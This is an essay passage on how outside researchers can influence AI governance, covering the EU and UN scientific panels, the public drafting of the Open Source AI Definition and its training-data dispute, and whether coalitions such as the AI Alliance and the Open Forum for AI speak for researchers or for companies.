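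Besides writing reports, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. A researcher outside the panel who finds a serious fault could therefore try to persuade its members to raise an alert. The Commission would still decide what to do about the panel's evidence.

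In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up, by resolution, a panel of 40 researchers from many regions and disciplines. The Secretary-General invites nominations and proposes the members, and the General Assembly appoints them. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from the same country or institution. This limit should make the panel more varied than JTC 21, where one employer can have people in several national delegations. But governments have the final vote, so a researcher who has embarrassed several of them might have trouble getting appointed.

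*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) reports that the UN panel published its first assessment of AI on 1 July 2026, the week before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI. Finlay, who was to help lead one of the sessions, describes the panel's job as building the evidence and the dialogue's as turning it into direction for policymakers. Because the resolution asks the panel for reports that don't prescribe policy, the assessment's wording is unlikely to appear in a law. A better test of its influence would be whether governments later cite its findings when they explain a new rule.

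Both panels suit established scientists better than volunteers. A student who contributes to EleutherAI's harness in the evenings is unlikely to get a place, but panel members may read a paper based on her work. She is more likely to help them if she publishes her data and code, since members will want to check any finding they rely on. Finlay also wants governments to pay for the infrastructure of open science, and to connect the UN panel with the government institutes that already test models.

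### A definition written in public

The Open Source AI Definition is the clearest example of outsiders' work becoming part of an official text. The Open Source Initiative developed it in four main stages:

1. In early 2024, volunteers formed working groups to study four systems: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and the computer-vision library OpenCV. They voted on which parts of each system people would need in order to use, study, modify and share it.
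2. Staff turned the results into drafts, and took comments through a public forum, online meetings and workshops in several countries.
3. Volunteers checked a larger set of models against the draft. This was the exercise that Pythia and Olmo passed.
4. The organisation's board adopted version 1.0 in October 2024.

Outsiders therefore supplied evidence, commented, and cast votes that informed the drafts, but the board made the decision. Its authority mattered most for training data, where the public process did not produce agreement.

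Supporters of a stricter rule argued that people need a model's training data to change the model, just as programmers need a program's source code to change the program. The Free Software Foundation, which has promoted users' right to study and change software since the 1980s, said in October 2024 that it could not call a machine-learning system free unless its training data was free too. The Open Source Initiative kept the softer rule, under which developers describe the data they can't legally share. Meta objected even to this rule because its Llama models did not meet it and the company wanted to keep calling them open source.

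A vote of all the participants might have been fairer, but it would have been hard to decide who counted as a participant, because anyone could post on the forum, including employees of companies that sell models. A board can at least explain its decision and answer for it, but its critics could appeal only to the same board that had overruled them.

The Open Source Initiative's definition came too late for the AI Act, which the EU had adopted a few months earlier. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its transparency rules if their developers release them under a free licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers don't have to publish training code or data to qualify. The third draft of the Code of Practice kept the exemption (European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)).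 A company can therefore qualify for the exemption with a model that doesn't meet the Initiative's definition.

The definition very probably had more influence on the G7's non-binding labels of May 2026. The organisation's staff helped to draft them, and the "open-source AI" label has almost the same unusual rule on training data as the 2024 definition. The separate label for fully open data gives the critics the stricter category they wanted.

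### Do coalitions speak for researchers or for companies?

Individual researchers rarely have time for all this, so many rely on coalitions to speak for them. But companies with money at stake may fund, lead or outnumber the researchers in these groups, then present their own interests as the community's. Nvidia and Microsoft led the open-weights letter of July 2026, which EleutherAI signed. IBM and Meta started the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI. The Open Source Initiative has accepted sponsorship from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

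Companies can also speak for openness without a coalition. Hugging Face and Mistral both publish open models, and the Commission invited them to its workshops for providers, where they could tell the chairs how the Code would affect open developers. A university group that studied those models would instead have been in the large meetings where participants used emojis.

The coalitions reply that companies don't control all of them. The Open Forum for AI, which called in September 2026 for the United States to develop more open models, describes itself as university-led. Carnegie Mellon University runs it, and its members include other universities and non-profits. People from industry and government take part as individual fellows. The Open Source Initiative says in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) that it led the forum's policy work. The forum argues that open models increase competition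 by lowering costs and giving users local control, and that developing them will take partners from industry, universities and government.

This is a reasonable reply on the question of leadership. Researchers and companies can also want the same thing for different reasons, and a company's support doesn't make an argument wrong. But a university-led group can still avoid subjects that would divide its members. The forum's statement promotes open-source AI and open-weight models together as alternatives to closed ones, although the Open Source Initiative elsewhere insists that the two are different. A company that publishes only weights has no reason to object to such a statement.

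A coalition's independence can be judged partly by whether it ever asks for something its corporate supporters would dislike. The Open Source AI Definition passes this test, since Llama and most other popular company models don't qualify as open source under it. A call for more investment in open models doesn't pass, because universities, chipmakers and cloud companies would all gain from it. The July letter doesn't pass either, because it didn't ask for researchers to have a say in the rules, which might have reduced the companies' own influence.

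Signing a letter can also lend a research group's reputation to a company whose other aims it doesn't share. Microsoft campaigned for open weights in 2026, but a year earlier it had asked European governments to make checks for large-scale illegal discrimination optional. A group that agrees with Microsoft about open weights but not about discrimination checks could sign the letter and also publish its own demands. Coalitions could help by naming who wrote each statement and who paid for the work, and by printing members' objections. Officials could then more easily tell which requests came from researchers.
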